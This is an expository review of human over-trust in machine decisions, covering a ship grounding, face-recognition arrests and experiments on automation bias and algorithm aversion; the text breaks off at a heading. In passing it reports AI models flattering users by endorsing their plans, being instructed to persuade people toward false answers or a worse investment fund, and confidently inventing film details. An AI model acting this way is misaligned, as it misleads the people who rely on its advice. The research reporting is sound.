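# Human over-trust in machine decisions and the complementary limits of human and machine judgement

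## What it means to over-trust a machine's decision

Over-trust in a machine is the belief that it is more reliable than it is. The machine can be anything that gives a decision or advice, such as a robot, an algorithm or an AI model. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The cable to its satellite-navigation antenna had come loose within an hour of departure, and for the rest of the voyage the officers relied on a position display that was no longer based on a satellite fix.

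The watch officers had evidence that the display was wrong. The second officer never saw a buoy that should have marked the traffic lane, though he told the master that he had. Lookouts reported tower lights, then a flashing red light, then blue and white water ahead, and he did nothing. He could also have checked the position on a separate radio-navigation receiver, which he knew was accurate in those waters. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

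In ordinary speech, the officers "trusted the machine too much". That phrase combines what they believed, what they did and what they failed to look at, which researchers treat separately.

### Belief and behaviour

Machine advice is any output that a person can accept or reject before deciding, such as a diagnosis, a position on a chart, or a list of faces that resemble a suspect. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that shaped much of the later work, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In their account, beliefs about the machine produce this attitude, which produces an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. From here on, "trust" means the belief about the machine's reliability, because only that belief can be true or false. "Reliance"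 means the behaviour, acting on the advice.

Trust in a machine is only loosely linked to use of it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Another may think poorly of a system but use it because there is nothing else. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice and concluded that questionnaires about trust do not reveal whether people relied on the advice appropriately. Participants can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

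Over-reliance means acting on wrong machine advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct machine advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, perhaps leading to the patient's death. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Researchers look for under-reliance less often. Of the 22 experiments, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Accident reports probably have the same bias, since a ship running aground prompts an investigation and a mill running somewhat below its potential does not.

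Automation bias is the tendency, before making a decision, to let an automated cue replace one's own search for evidence. About seven in the evening, the Royal Majesty's chief officer saw a target on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the traffic lanes, but he did not confirm it by eye. He later explained that the central console had shown he didn't need to. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a shoal about 17 miles to the west. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction or indication, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. The officers made both kinds of error when they accepted a false position and missed a fault that the autopilot could not detect.

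Courts are now hearing cases about the same lapse in police work. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit against a detective who, the plaintiff says, had him arrested for cheque fraud based only on a face-recognition match. The plaintiff had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Police may still use a match as a lead, but they need corroboration before arresting someone because of it.

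### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a forecaster attaches 90% confidence to a hundred answers, about ninety should be right. The idea applies both to the confidence a machine reports in its output and to a person's confidence in the machine. Someone who expects a machine to be right 95% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, over-trusts it by 15 percentage points, whatever they do with its advice. Lee and See add a second property, resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust varies with differences in what the machine can do. A user may be right about the machine's average accuracy and still trust it as much on the cases it handles badly as on the ones it handles well.

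Some scores that look like a machine's stated confidence measure something else. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), a civil-liberties group's lawsuit, concerns Robert Dillon, whom police arrested on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The investigating officer's notes recorded "a 93% match on facial features". According to the complaint, such a score measures how similar two digital templates of a face are, not the probability that the two pictures show the same man. If the real offender is missing from the database, every candidate the software returns is wrong, however high the score. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), a sympathetic news report, confuses the two when it says the software reached its conclusion "with 93 percent confidence".

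The complaint, whose allegations no court has yet tested, also describes how a machine's error can be mistaken for independent evidence. Police put Dillon's photograph in a line-up with pictures of men who resembled him, and a restaurant manager picked him out. But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man on the video, so he was bound to be the closest face in the set, and her choice did not independently confirm the match. An independent search of licence-plate cameras had found neither of his vehicles in the county, but the officer left that out of the warrant application.

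### A hundred yes-or-no cases

Suppose a person makes a hundred yes-or-no decisions with a machine's advice. The machine is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. The person follows 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Person follows | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 76 (decision right) | 4 (decision wrong: under-reliance) | 80 |
| Machine wrong | 12 (decision wrong: over-reliance) | 8 (decision right) | 20 |
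| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The person overrides the machine twelve times, correcting eight of its errors and introducing four new ones. With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one. The final decisions are therefore right in 76 + 8 = 84 cases, four more than the machine would have managed alone, even though the person over-relies on the machine in 12 of its 20 errors, or 60%.

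The 88% rate of following is a poor measure of how well someone judges when to follow the machine. Someone who followed it in 88 out of 100 cases chosen at random would, on average, accept 70.4 right answers and 17.6 wrong ones, and get 72.8% of decisions correct. Someone who could identify every error the machine made, but still followed it 88 times, could accept all 80 right answers and only 8 wrong ones, and get 92% correct.

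Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build their definitions on this separation. They compare a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, and divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the machine too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The remedies may differ. A person who misjudges the machine's accuracy may only need to learn the true figure, while a person who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones needs better information about each case, or more reason to study it.

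*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model that drew on several kinds of input gave advice that was right in 75% of trials, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 75%. Participants who saw only its overall advice followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials. Those given separate advice for each kind of input, with explanations, did so in 66.9%. The second group scored higher because they followed the model more often and it was usually right. The groups did not differ in how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones. When participants overrode the model, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

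Guo and colleagues point out that when a person with a machine does better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, the person seems to have relied on the machine too little. Yet in several experiments with this result, most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying on the machine too much. Counting errors of each type therefore does not by itself show whether a person trusts the machine too much or too little.

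The table also doesn't show what the person believed. Imagine someone who would be right in 70 cases out of 100 alone, knows that the machine is right in 80, and has no way to spot its errors. It is sensible for this person to follow the machine every time. They will over-rely on it in all 20 cases where it is wrong, but they don't over-trust it, because they know how accurate it is. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes two ways to judge such reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the advice turns out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the machine could be expected to do better than the person, whatever the outcome. The second is fairer to the decision-maker, but it requires an estimate of how the person would have done alone, which is often missing outside experiments. People can also over-trust a machine they seldom follow, as when a surgeon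 rates a program too highly but rates herself higher still.

### What the person would have answered alone

"Following" also includes agreement, and a person may reach the same answer as the machine without being influenced by it. Suppose the person in the table writes down an answer before seeing the advice, and these first answers are right in 70 cases: 58 of the 80 where the machine is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Person and machine then disagree in 34 cases. If the person changes an answer only after a disagreement, the totals in the table mean that the person switches to the machine's answer in 18 of the 22 disagreements where the machine is right, and gives up a correct answer in 4 of the 12 where it is wrong.

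Of the 12 cases of over-reliance, the person would have got 8 wrong without the machine, and the advice caused the other 4. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the word over-reliance only for those 4, where the person abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice. Guo and colleagues likewise measure reliance only where the person's first answer differs from the advice, which here gives 22 switches in 34 disagreements, or 65%, compared with 88% in the table. Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten compare the final decision with the advice, ten take the first answer into account, and two use another scheme. Counting all 12 cases, which fits the definition above and gives 60% in this example, measures the share of the machine's errors that the person fails to catch. Counting only the 4 measures the harm that the advice adds. Two studies can therefore report very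 different rates for the same behaviour, and a reader has to know which count each of them used.

The first answers also show whether combining the two judgements improved accuracy. Complementarity means that the combined decisions are more accurate than those of either the person or the machine alone. The pair achieves this here, with 84 of the hundred cases correct, compared with 70 for the person and 80 for the machine. If the person alone had been right in 90 cases, the same 84 would have been a loss of accuracy. Guo and colleagues note that in many studies the combination is less accurate than the AI alone. The possible gain depends on how often the person and the machine are wrong on the same cases. Here both first answers are wrong in 8 cases, so choosing between them cannot give a correct decision in those cases.

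### Limits on both sides

People have limited time, attention and memory. A watch officer cannot recalculate the ship's position every minute while also keeping a lookout, and a machine that needed checking at every step would save no labour. Lee and See describe trust as a substitute for supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. Using a machine therefore normally involves some reliance on it without checking.

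Machines have only the inputs that people and sensors give them. The Royal Majesty's autopilot received a position and a signal that the position was no longer valid, but its makers had not programmed it to use the signal. Machines also have limited computing time, because an answer has to arrive while it is still useful. An anytime algorithm gives better answers the longer it runs, so stopping it early means a worse answer. The user sees the answer but seldom learns how a longer run would have changed it.

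Human and machine limits differ, so a person and a machine might be able to cover for each other. With its antenna connected, the satellite receiver could fix the ship's position far out of sight of land, which no lookout could do. The lookouts could see the colour of the water, which the autopilot could not detect. On the night of the grounding, the right information was on the bridge but did not lead to a change of course.

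Why do people over-trust machines even when they can see contrary evidence? How does saving computing time lead to wrong decisions? Under what conditions do the limits of human and machine judgement offset each other, so that the two don't fail on the same cases?

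## How often people follow wrong machine advice, and how often they reject right advice

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by giving people a task with known answers and a machine that is wrong on some of them, then counting how often people go along with the machine's errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, did this with students in a simple flight simulator. All the students watched a set of gauges, and half also had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. When the computer failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although they had been told in training that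 the gauges were always right.

Robinette and colleagues (2016) used a more realistic setting in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot guided each participant through a building, and it guided half of them badly. Minutes later, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot somewhere else instead of leaving the way they had come in. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not go back the way they had come.

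This is probably the best-known result in the field, but it is easy to overinterpret. The sample is small, and people in a university experiment may reasonably assume that nobody will let a robot lead them into a fire. The result does show that seeing the robot perform badly once, a few minutes earlier, did not make anyone ignore it.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Alan Wagner, one of the evacuation researchers, later worked on a larger study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), which ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and then with 423 online. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol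 it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that a mistake could kill children. The robot told participants that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, people in the laboratory reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and people online 67.3%. They reversed their decisions on whether to fire at similar rates. In the laboratory, first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8%. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

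The participants could infer almost nothing about the robot's ability from how often it disagreed with them, because they never learned which answers were right and had little confidence in their own memory. Someone who is only guessing will disagree half the time even with a perfect adviser. Holbrook and colleagues, however, think it would have been reasonable to infer that the robot was useless, since it admitted to being fallible and then disagreed half the time. The over-trust lay in the participants' prior belief about the robot's ability at the task, which they rated at 3.78 out of 5 in the online experiment, compared with 2.85 for their own. Given that belief, it was sensible to switch to the robot's answer.

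### Guidance that is right half the time

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, a Lancaster University study published in 2026, Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed 295 people 80 faces, half of them photographs and half made by AI. Each face came with a prediction, "real" or "synthetic", which the researchers attributed to an AI for some participants and to people for others. On average, participants agreed with 30.3 of the 40 right predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. The researchers conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful.

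That conclusion doesn't follow because, as explained earlier, people would often have given the same answer alone. A comparison group without guidance got 67% of such faces right. If the participants had ignored the predictions, they would still have agreed with about 27 of the 40 right ones and 13 of the 40 wrong ones, just from looking at the faces. Compared with that, they got three or four more faces right when the guidance was right, and about four fewer when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 66%, no better than without help. Even this comparison may make the guidance look better than it was, since viewers in the earlier research had averaged 71% on the particular faces used here.

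The source of the guidance made no detectable difference. On average, participants agreed with 17.9 wrong predictions when they thought these came from an AI and 16.7 when they thought they came from people. However, in the AI group, participants who viewed AI more favourably were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Trust in other people had no such effect among those who thought the guidance came from people. The study paid everyone £5 regardless of performance, so participants had no financial incentive to be accurate.

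Wrong guidance therefore influenced people much less here than in the drone simulation. One obvious difference is that the face stayed on the screen and people could study it, while the symbol in the drone task had disappeared.

### Experts

Professionals, like students and online volunteers, sometimes follow wrong machine advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Each suggestion was a category on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and the researchers had made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so for 82.3% and 45.5%.

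Experience helped, but even veteran readers did far worse when shown a wrong suggestion. The drop in their performance does not measure how often they accepted bad advice. The scale has several categories, so a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category. The images with wrong suggestions may also have been harder.

Fingerprint examiners make errors in both directions when they use a candidate's rank as evidence. Their matching software returns a ranked list of candidates, and earlier research that Pearson and colleagues cite found that examiners make more false matches near the top of the list and miss more true matches further down. The face-recognition arrests described earlier began with the output of similar software.

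### Refusing advice that is right

The best-known evidence that people reject good machine advice is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. Participants chose whether a statistical model or a person would make a set of forecasts, and were paid according to how accurate the forecasts were. Some had first watched the model forecast and seen it make mistakes. They were less likely than the others to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Participants forgave a human forecaster's errors more readily than the model's.

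This is compatible with the evacuation experiment, where people saw a robot fail and followed it anyway, because participants in the two studies faced different kinds of decision. Dietvorst's participants chose in advance who should do the job, and they had an alternative and time to think. Robinette's participants had smoke in the corridor and a robot pointing the way.

Operators' slow responses to alarms are an older example of under-reliance. Designers usually set an alarm to go off at the slightest deviation, because missing a fault is worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 checks, 10 of which involve a real fault, and the alarm catches all 10 but also goes off in 1% of the other cases. That gives about 110 alarms, of which about 100 are false. An operator who learns to respond slowly is right that most alarms are false, but will also respond slowly to the 10 real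 faults.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, removed that imbalance. Eighty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors, judging whether products were faulty from the length of bars on a screen. Half the products were faulty. Some students had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and others had one that was right 70% of the time. The researchers set the task's difficulty so that a student working alone should be right about 80% of the time. Students would therefore have done best by always following the more accurate aid and ignoring the less accurate one.

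In Wiczorek and Meyer's study, students relied too little on a good aid and too much on a poor one. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right made them use the good aid more, but did not make them use the poor one less. Wiczorek and Meyer had expected people to weigh their trust in the aid against their confidence in themselves, but confidence had no effect on reliance. They suspect that people treat an aid as a colleague and share the work with it, regardless of how good it is. If so, the same habit can cause both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a person who gives every machine a moderate amount of weight will use the good ones too little and the bad ones too much.

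People can also make both errors in a single task. Pearson and colleagues mention a face-matching experiment in which people using a simulated recognition system did worse than the system would have done alone. They overturned some of its correct answers and did not correct its mistakes.

### Which error costs more

In *Robophobia*, the law professor Andrew Keane Woods argues that researchers and lawmakers worry about the wrong error. He says people expect near perfection from machines while tolerating enormous risk from each other, and that this bias causes deaths. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the governor shut down the test programme. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state that year, and the governor announced no new policy. Woods also cites medical studies in which patients would pay more for a human provider even after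 hearing that the human was less effective. Doctors have preferred their own intuition to statistical models since the 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Meehl began to publicise how well such models predict.

The core of the argument is sound. A machine should be judged by whether it does better than whatever people would use instead. If an experiment counted only how often people accept wrong advice, anyone who sensibly defers to a more accurate machine would score badly, like the person described earlier who is right in 70 cases and follows a machine that is right in 80.

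Some of Woods's evidence is weaker than the argument. The vandalism of a hitchhiking robot and the plots of science-fiction films reveal little about how people treat advice. The road figures come from Tesla, which reported one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver-assistance system on, against one per 492,000 miles for all US traffic. But human drivers supervised the system and chose which roads to use it on, so the comparison can't show how well the system drives on its own. The Uber car also had a test driver, who failed to intervene, so that case fits poorly with a theory that people distrust machines too much. Woods accepts that people sometimes rely too much on machines, including ones they distrusted at first.

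Whether following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice depends on how much better the person or the machine is at the task. In the drone simulation, people were much better than the robot, so deferring to it made their decisions much worse. In the tasks Meehl studied, the statistical models usually did better than the clinicians, so rejecting the models' advice was the more harmful error.

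### What people say and what they do

Much of the evidence for aversion, including the patient surveys that Woods cites, consists of stated preferences. When researchers also measure behaviour, it often differs from those preferences.

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, published three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in 2026. *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the design. Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then decided how much of a stake to invest, received advice from a randomly assigned adviser, and could change the amount. Real money depended on the result. Advice from the person and from the AI changed their decisions by about the same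 amount. In the experiment that measured trust, people who distrusted AI more had a stronger preference for a human adviser, but the AI's advice did not influence them any less. *What is the role of preferences in learning from advice* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) presents two earlier games with the same structure and 26 or 32 rounds of investment.

Musso and Kappes found in their experiments that disliking AI gives little protection against its influence. They did not assess whether the advice was good, so their results do not show whether that influence did harm.

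*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found an even wider gap in three experiments with 1,176 people. Participants followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them, but most chose the professional when they could pick an adviser. This fits the contrast between Dietvorst's experiment and Robinette's. People may be averse to a machine when choosing an adviser but lose that aversion once they see plausible advice from it.

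Not every study agrees. In a study by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi, described in University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), 3,600 Americans saw US stock market forecasts from human analysts, AI or both together. People adjusted their expectations less when AI had a part in the forecast. A bare forecast contains no reasoning to assess, so perhaps people can judge it only by its source.

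People can also rate a machine's advice highly without changing their behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, recruited 600 people, a quarter of them to act as advisers. The rest decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, after a live text chat with an AI model, a chat with another person, or no chat. They rated the AI as far more trustworthy and rational than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but these differences could be due to chance.

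The participants probably weren't resisting advice from a source they admired, because the AI's advice differed little from the human advisers'. Where advisers named a sum, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When the researchers put the question to the same model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation it drifted towards what the user already wanted, and it endorsed the user's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Because there is no correct amount to give, the study can't be used to measure over-reliance either. But its results suggest that a high trust rating shouldn't be treated as a sign that advice has changed anything.

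People also report their own reliance inaccurately. In the Lancaster study, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with an average of 49.7 of its 80 predictions. Those who said they had ignored it agreed with an average of 43.5.

### Feedback, difficulty and stakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

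In the first experiment, 123 students found out the correct answer after each conversation with a model. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those with a helpful model adopted its answer, compared with 80% of those with a mixed one and 61% of those whose model had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. The students learned, but slowly. They rated the unhelpful model as much the least reliable, yet most of those who used it still followed its answer.

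Without feedback, the learning disappeared. Jones and colleagues report that people who could see the correct answers followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. When people couldn't see the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. The content of the arguments didn't reveal the unhelpful model either. On the final question of the first experiment, whether the model argued for something true or false made no significant difference, and the false claims did slightly better, at 82% against 76%.

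This partly reconciles the older results. Dietvorst's participants saw forecasts alongside outcomes and judged more harshly, while Holbrook's saw no outcomes and kept deferring to noise. But feedback also has to be clear. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, seeing how investments turned out weakened people's preference for the AI's advice, because returns don't reliably show whether a recommendation was good. Wiczorek and Meyer found that even prompt, accurate feedback did not stop people from using a poor aid.

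How difficult the person finds the task matters at least as much. In the drone simulation, people who held out against the robot had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, while those who gave way had started at 49. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their unhelpful model's success rate had fallen to 35% by the fourth conversation, then rose to 61% in the fifth, for which they had picked a question the participant felt unsure about. This is partly reasonable, since an unsure person has more to gain from advice, but it also means that people are most likely to accept a machine's errors when they are least able to detect them.

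The effect of stakes is harder to isolate, because none of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the task the same. People deferred to a robot that gave random advice even when they imagined that children could die. The imagined deaths did have some effect, since participants were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian". People also follow wrong advice when real money is at stake. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every possible outcome, though not obviously so at a glance. They earned more for choosing well, according to the University of Bayreuth (2026). Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that there were 3,700 participants and that a chatbot promoting the worse fund cut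 the share of correct choices from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice made no difference.

In that experiment, the chatbot influenced people more than human advisers did. Jones and colleagues also found AI advisers more persuasive than human ones (83% against 65%), but the Lancaster study and Musso and Kappes found no difference. The format of the advice may partly explain these mixed results, since the machine could hold a conversation in the studies where it had an advantage, while the guidance in the Lancaster study was a one-word label.

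### What planted errors leave out

Experiments with planted errors measure how often people accept wrong advice when they receive it, but not how often they would receive it in practice. The predictions in the Lancaster study were wrong half the time, which is too often for any commercial product to be viable. If people accept 60% of a machine's errors, a machine that is wrong in half of all cases causes 30 bad decisions in a hundred, and one that is wrong in 2% of cases causes about one. The acceptance rate may also differ between the two machines, because people may check a machine less when it is rarely wrong.

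In the fund experiment, the chatbot raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. If those effects held however often the advice was right, people would gain on average from a chatbot that recommended the right fund more than about 60% of the time. Yet the same people would look dangerously gullible if judged only on the half of the experiment where the advice was wrong.

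Researchers also choose which errors to plant. Holbrook and colleagues generated theirs at random, and Jones and colleagues told their model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. A machine's natural errors may be easier to spot than these if they are absurd, or harder if they fall on cases that people also find difficult. Participants usually can't take the steps a careful person would take outside the laboratory, such as looking something up, asking a colleague or coming back to it the next day. Jones and colleagues told theirs not to use Google. Participants also seldom choose whether to have the machine, so the average includes people who would never ask an AI for financial advice.

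Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, linked the questions that American investors asked an AI assistant on a wealth-management platform to their actual trades. After they began using it, investors shifted from individual shares towards index funds by 7.6 percentage points. The return they could expect to lose through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for those who had been least diversified. The investors had chosen to use the assistant, so the result may not hold for people who avoid it. The result also averages over good and bad answers, so some investors could have followed bad advice without it showing in the average.

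## Why people fail to check the machine's answer

To catch a machine's error, a person has to notice that its answer might be wrong, look for independent evidence, compare it with the answer, and then overrule the machine. If any of these steps fails, the error goes uncorrected. On the Royal Majesty, the chief officer never searched for the buoy by eye, and the second officer did not act on the lookouts' reports.

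### Expecting the machine to be right

People check an answer less when they expect it to be right. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, puts this into a simple formula. A user starts from a stated reliability, r, and gives that statement as much weight as k observed answers. After seeing n answers, m of them right, the user believes the machine's reliability to be

(k × r + m) / (k + n)

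Suppose the maker says the machine is right 90% of the time, and the user gives this claim the weight of ten answers. After 30 correct answers, the user's estimate of the machine's accuracy is (9 + 30) / 40, or 97.5%. With one error among the 30, it would be 95%. In Trattner's model, people check less as this estimate rises and as checking takes more effort, and they check more when they are confident that they can judge the evidence themselves.

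Trattner has explored this theory only in simulations, but some of the earlier experiments he draws on support parts of it. In one, people checked an automated aid's advice more if they had seen the aid fail than if they had only heard that it could. A printed warning that a chatbot makes mistakes therefore probably prompts less checking than seeing it make one. That would fit the drone simulation, where most people deferred to the robot even though it said it could be wrong.

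### Watching a machine that seldom fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, a very influential paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) explains why people are poor at monitoring machines. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, she writes that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system stops working, and the operator will be no better at that. Some managers made operators write the readings in a log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

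Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The readings stay normal, so the operator may see no trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Psychologists disagree about why people pay too little attention to automated systems. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system, occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when there is too little to do. If an employer takes other work away from the operator, monitoring should improve on Parasuraman and Manzey's account and get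 worse on Young and Stanton's. Both could be right, since the first could apply to a pilot on a busy approach to an airport and the second to an officer on a quiet night at sea.

Neither account fits someone who asks an AI model a question. That person reads the answer, and each answer is new, so if they fail to check it, lapsed attention is unlikely to be the main reason.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

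People often look something up, or hold back from deciding, because they notice that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on whether access to an AI model changes this. The experiments asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let everyone decline to answer. Some participants could also ask an AI model for advice, and in the last experiment its advice appeared automatically.

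The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up. It was wrong almost every time. Monica drives a Toyota Aygo in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but when asked about her car, the model named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that it reflected her practical nature.

In experiment 1a, the participants queried the model live, and about 10% of requests failed. The later experiments used recorded answers. In experiments 2 to 4, the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. All percentages in this table are shares of the questions asked.

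| Experiment | People | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
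| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with AI advice almost never answered "I don't know". Unpaid participants with the AI were right about a third as often as those without it, at 9.2% against 27.5% over the last three experiments. Participants with the AI were also much more confident. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 75.9 with the AI and 29.6 without it. With payment, it was 73.5 and 37.7. The news report *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents the fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% alongside the accuracy and confidence figures, but these come from different experiments.

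The researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy does not measure the average effect of AI advice. They also tried three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three got the question about Monica's car wrong but were often right on the others, so access to one of them might well have raised accuracy.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the loss of "I don't know" can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The tool was indeed unreliable, but the participants couldn't have known that because they had no feedback. Anyone used to getting good answers about films from an AI also had some reason to expect them here. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" disappears to the same extent when the AI is usually right, and in that case its disappearance might do no harm.

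The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence of a problem. People were right 18 percentage points less often with the AI's advice than they were alone, so the advice must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one in at least 18 cases out of a hundred. Some of those right answers were surely lucky guesses, but people still gave them up for made-up ones.

Payment helped somewhat. In experiment 3, paid participants asked for the AI's advice an average of 4.53 times in six questions, compared with 5.27 times for unpaid participants. They also said "I don't know" a little more often and got more answers right. Payment increased "I don't know" answers by similar amounts with and without the AI, although the researchers had predicted a smaller increase with it.

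Even so, the paid participants with the AI answered far too often. Under the payment rule, anyone less than 50% sure was better off declining. In experiment 3, these participants answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, losing an average of about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without the AI lost about 3 cents. The researchers didn't record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so it is unclear whether payment led people to search for evidence or only to trust their own memory more.

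### The effort and time of a search

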